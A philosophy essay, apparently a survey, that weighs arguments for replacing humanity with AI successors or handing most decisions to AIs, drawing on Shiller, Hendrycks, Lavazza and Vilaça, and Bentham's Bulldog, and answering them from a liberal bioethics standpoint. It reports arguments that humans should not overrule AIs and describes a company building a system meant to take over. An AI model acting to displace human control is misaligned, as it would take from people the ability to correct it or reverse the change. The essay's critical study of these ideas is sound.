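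Step 3 comes from the enhancement debate. Shiller compares it to Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, and thinks that principle already gives would-be parents a reason to prefer artificial children. Like the liberal critics, he is indifferent to species, since he thinks it makes no moral difference that the children would be made of silicon. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are new, because defenders of embryo editing did not have to show that the resulting children would be conscious or that the rest of humanity could die out comfortably.

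Shiller supports step 3 by starting from the common belief that we shouldn't wreck the climate for our own gain. The non-identity problem arises here too, since different people will be born under a dirty energy policy than under a clean one. Shiller argues that if the dirty policy is still wrong, it is wrong because it produces worse lives, whoever lives them. By the same reasoning, producing better lives should count in favour of a choice.

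A liberal critic can explain the climate case differently, by saying that whoever lives in 2200 will have a right to a habitable planet, which our pollution would violate. (Philosophers disagree about whether people can complain about a choice they owe their existence to.) On this view, couples who keep having human children violate nobody's rights, since an artificial mind that is never made has no interests to harm. So denying that the species has moral standing isn't enough to reach Shiller's conclusion. He also needs the claim that we should create better lives in place of worse ones, and someone can favour leaving genetic choices to parents without believing that.

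A critic who accepts procreative beneficence has fewer replies available, but can still deny that what holds for one couple holds for everyone. The principle applies to a couple choosing among the children they could have while the rest of the world stays the same. For example, the world may well be better off if one farmer's son becomes a surgeon, but it would be a disaster if every farmer's son did.

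Liberal critics could also propose improving human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair our bodies, and that AI was already advancing faster than our ability to fix our own psychology. AI has kept advancing quickly, but the progress has been in what machines can do, and a machine that does difficult work brilliantly may have no wellbeing. His argument about resources is better. If the land and energy that sustain one enhanced person could sustain ten artificial minds, each with a life twice as good, the machines would have twenty times as much wellbeing, and anyone who wants as much wellbeing as possible should prefer them. Shiller allows that a few small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity, so he objects mainly to how much of the planet we use.

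He asks readers who find the conclusion absurd to say which assumption is false, and suggests three answers. Perhaps artificial minds are impossible, or we could never recognise one. Perhaps nothing could replace the value of human beings. Or perhaps we owe very little to future generations, which he considers an extreme view. Cohen's attachment to valuable things that already exist would justify the second answer, but liberal critics who think that only effects on individuals matter can't give that answer. Their best answer is a milder version of the third, that we owe a great deal to whoever will exist but don't owe it to anyone to create the happiest possible beings.

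### Weighing wellbeing by connection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, agrees that impartial utilitarianism leads to replacement, and sees this as an objection to the theory. He proposes multiplying each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to whoever is judging, and adding up the results. Connectedness measures how much of the judge's pattern of memories, relationships and projects the other being carries. Utilitarians in effect set it at 1 for everyone, while egoists set it at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else.

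Hendrycks compares a billion deeply fulfilled humans with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each human has a wellbeing of 100 and each AI has 0.01, the humans' total is 100 billion and the AIs' is a trillion, so a utilitarian should prefer the AIs.

On Hendrycks's account, beings that carry the same piece of information share the credit for it, so the total connectedness of a population cannot exceed 1. If humans carried 99% of their community's pattern and AIs carried 1%, humans would contribute 0.99 × 100 = 99 and AIs would contribute 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Doubling the number of AIs would halve each one's share without increasing their combined share.

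This view blocks replacement, but liberal critics should be reluctant to accept it. It implies that a newcomer would count for very little until the community had absorbed her, and that someone with ordinary habits and opinions would count for less than an eccentric. Liberal critics can protect human beings more simply by saying that living people have rights that nobody may override for the sake of greater total value.

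### Successors for an uninhabitable Earth

Replacing humanity with AI is easier to defend if humanity is doomed anyway. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine that climate change or incurable viruses are slowly making Earth uninhabitable for us. They think human beings have great value, possibly the greatest in the universe if we are alone in it, and they want to preserve part of that value by preparing humanoid robots to succeed us.

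Many of Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would imitate particular people, much like the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* that studies a seriously ill girl so it can take her place if she dies. These robots would learn a person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections, and would receive that person's memories as stories, images and sounds. The robots probably wouldn't be conscious as we are, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they could still behave morally and preserve knowledge, and might restart life from chemicals or speed up evolution until conscious beings existed again.

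There probably couldn't be billions of robots, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça consider the young, people of outstanding goodness, and artists with rich inner lives. They suspect that majorities could never settle the question, and suggest that people vote to leave it to a machine-learning system. But someone would have to choose the system's training data and objective, which would raise the same disagreements. A lottery would be simpler and would treat people as equals.

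Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks what a world of unconscious robots would be worth. He grants that, on some theories of personal identity, a woman could survive as such a robot if her beliefs and memories kept functioning. He also grants that goods such as knowledge and achievement may not consist in experience. But he doubts that many of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano superbly or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks the case for successors is much stronger if they would be conscious.

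Erler also worries that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. He adds that a network of friendly AIs that could stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with the robots could presumably also stop it from wiping us out.

In *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) answer that they don't want to hasten our extinction. They want to prevent it and also to have robots as insurance in case prevention fails. They also suggest hybrid successors that would combine digital devices with lab-grown brain tissue. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to another critic, Walter Glannon, they say that unconscious robots would have instrumental value because they could work to bring consciousness back.

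On this account, the robots would be like a seed bank, which feels nothing but can still be very valuable. Its value depends on the chance that something will grow. If the robots had no realistic prospect of restoring conscious life, they would be like Erler's sleepwalkers. Liberal critics could support the plan as long as it didn't take resources from people who might still be saved, but this account doesn't support replacing people who could have survived.

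### What the liberal critics have written about AI

Philosophers who share one of Shiller's premises may reject the others, so we can't infer what Savulescu, Harris and Buchanan think about AI succession from their views on enhancement. In 2018 Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini proposed an artificial moral adviser, a program that would help people apply their own values and leave the decision to them. Lavazza and Vilaça recount that Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have also argued that people need biological moral enhancement to reduce the risk of extinction.

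Harris has come closer to the question. His *Reading The Minds of Those Who Never Lived* (2019) discusses the challenges of superintelligent AI and "reasonably intelligent humans" together. *The “Life” of the Mind* (2024) asks whether something that isn't biologically alive could be a person, by which Harris means a creature who knows that it has a mind. Even if such persons are possible, it doesn't follow that they should replace us. Buchanan's arguments about human nature and moral status concern altered human beings, so we can't infer from them what he thinks of artificial successors.

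### Killing, displacing and deciding for others

Shiller and the liberal critics agree that nobody may kill people to make room for machines. But machines could also displace people without anyone killing them. If a government gave so much farmland to data centres that its citizens couldn't afford food, it would violate their rights even if it never forced anybody to leave.

Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that would turn electricity into euphoria thousands of times more intense than ours. He says no, because officials hold public assets like these in trust for their community. Liberal critics can agree without accepting his theory of connectedness, since the parks belong to the residents and the computer's euphoria doesn't exist yet.

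Shiller writes about what we should do "as a species", but a species doesn't make decisions, so either billions of people decide separately or some people decide for the rest. If everyone decides separately, a single community that keeps having children will prevent extinction, and Shiller accepts that its members may be within their rights. If an AI company decides for the rest by building a system that it expects to take over, it is deciding other people's futures without asking them, and sincere concern for the wellbeing of machines would not excuse that.

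Liberal premises allow a couple to have no children, or to raise an artificial child if that becomes possible, and to urge other people to do the same. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This gives us a reason to create them without requiring humanity to disappear.

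### Evidence of consciousness

Nobody doubts that the girl with the edited memory is conscious, because she has a human brain and behaves like other children. Shiller thinks we could judge machines much as we judge animals. If machines behave as we do because of similar internal processes, we should conclude that they have similar experiences.

A system trained on human writing will talk convincingly about its inner life whether or not it has one. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner devised a test for machine consciousness, with questions on topics such as reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that advanced language models could easily pass it unless their developers restricted what the models learned. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that an AI without a metabolism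 would be a philosophical zombie, which acts like a conscious being but feels nothing. The argument relies on idealism, the disputed view that mind is more basic than matter, so it hardly settles whether such an AI would be conscious.

Doubt about whether machines are conscious does not by itself rule out replacing people with them if the goal is to maximise expected wellbeing. If the machines would, if conscious, have twenty times the wellbeing of the people they replaced, replacement has the higher expected value once the chance that they are conscious exceeds 5%. A better objection is that people can wait for better evidence and lose only the benefits of starting sooner, while replacing people with machines that turn out not to be conscious would leave the world to things that feel nothing.

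### Continuity with existing people

The edited girl grows up in a human family and learns its language and jokes, but whether an artificial mind could be one of us depends partly on what we are. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares two answers. Animalists think each of us is a human organism, which would mean that no computer system could be one of us. Other philosophers think each of us is a mind, in which case some artificial minds might be.

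People who write about the survival of humanity often don't say exactly whom "humanity" includes. Toby Ord, for example, counts any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Sauchelli observes that such writers need an account of "us" broad enough to include our evolved descendants and narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI.

For liberal critics, continuity doesn't affect how much a successor's interests count, but it does affect what living people lose. A cook who has spent thirty years perfecting her recipes needs successors who eat if anyone is to use them. If she could upload her mind and regarded the result as herself, she might lose little by being replaced, but she would gain nothing similar from a stranger that had learned to cook from her books. Most people would probably find less continuity with artificial minds than with gene-edited great-grandchildren. Shiller's fifth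 step, that humanity could die out with little loss to the living, therefore needs more support than his remark that the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

### Consent to being governed

Neither a genetically edited child nor an artificial mind can consent in advance to how it is made. But liberal critics leave genetic choices to parents partly because those choices mostly affect the family. Developers who created a successor to humanity would change everyone's life, so they can't claim the same freedom.

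Chin and colleagues mention the Way of the Future, a religion that its founder tried to establish in 2015 to worship a godhead based on AI. They warn that an ideology of letting AI set humanity's goals may soon become more popular. A liberal state should let people join such a religion and let a machine run their own lives, but it shouldn't let them put a machine in charge of other people's lives.

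In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. (Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the piece as a guest of the research organisation Forethought.) AIs could be more virtuous than we are, because developers can select for virtue in a way that evolution didn't. They could also be cleverer, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid change. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument, since every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably has too. Before any handover, there should be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, and have done well at smaller tasks such as running a company.

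On this view, letting humans overrule such AIs would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. Citizens who want a say in how they live are more like a patient than a chess beginner. A patient may refuse an operation, even if her surgeon is right that it would be best for her, because it is her body.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if digital minds are persons, they deserve political rights, including the vote. They could be so numerous that they would make nearly all the decisions, and humans could keep control only by disenfranchising them. Equal rights could therefore bring about AI succession without force or fraud.

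But it matters how the new voters come to exist. If a political party could make nine billion digital copies of its most loyal supporter overnight, it would outvote all of humanity, and the election would be unfair. Citizens may limit how many digital minds anyone creates, because such a limit wrongs nobody who already exists. Once the minds exist, it would be hard to justify denying them a vote on the grounds that they are made of silicon. Liberal critics therefore have good reason to want public rules on creating digital persons before any company starts making them.

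The argument also relies on how many digital minds there could be. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by Bostrom that they could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, and concludes that taking away one person's political voice is worthwhile if it benefits billions of others. Nearly all of those others don't exist yet. If we don't owe it to possible beings to create them, their numbers can't justify disenfranchising people now, although anyone who did create them would owe them decent treatment.

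Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans would keep the solar system and AIs would direct the use of resources in the rest of the universe. That would be much easier to accept, because few people's plans involve other galaxies. Humans could also take advice from AIs without handing over power, along the lines Savulescu and Giubilini proposed. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that advice would be enough, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People do tend to behave this way, but those who ignore good advice can still take it later.

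### Reversibility

Although the girl can't undo her edit, other parents could stop choosing edits like hers if they turned out badly, and she could perhaps have her own children's genes edited back. But nobody could correct a mistake about extinction, as Lavazza and Vilaça point out when they discuss choosing the wrong traits for our successors.

A handover of power might be reversible. For an early handover, Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, by which humans could take back control. But the process would work only if the AIs obeyed the law when humans invoked it. It would therefore depend on the AIs' good character, and humans would need it most if that character turned out to be bad.

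Bentham's Bulldog replies that human power can be hard to reverse too, because people have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. This is true, and if humans mistreated billions of digital minds in the meantime, delay would do terrible harm. But slaveholders grew old and died, and later generations abolished slavery. Rulers that never died and could outthink everyone might never give their subjects a chance at similar reform. Humans who keep power can still hand it over later, but they may be unable to get it back once they do.

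### Which premises carry over

Two liberal premises apply to artificial minds just as they apply to edited children. If an artificial mind is a person, its not being human is no reason to discount its interests. And nobody may kill, rob or deceive living people to make room for it, however good its life would be.

The liberal case for welcoming better-off successors needs evidence about AI that nobody had to supply for embryos, because we already know a great deal about how people with good memories fare. Supporters of AI succession would have to show that an artificial mind has a life that can go well or badly, and that it would probably go better than ours. They would also have to show that people now alive agree to the change, and they can't presume this agreement from the developers' good intentions.

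Parents' freedom to choose for their own children gives developers no right to choose a successor for everyone. Procreative beneficence also fails as an argument for extinction, because a couple's reasons for preferring one possible child to another aren't reasons for everybody to stop having human children. Shiller could drop the principle and appeal directly to total wellbeing, but that relies on a separate moral theory, which a liberal critic can reject while still believing that species doesn't matter.
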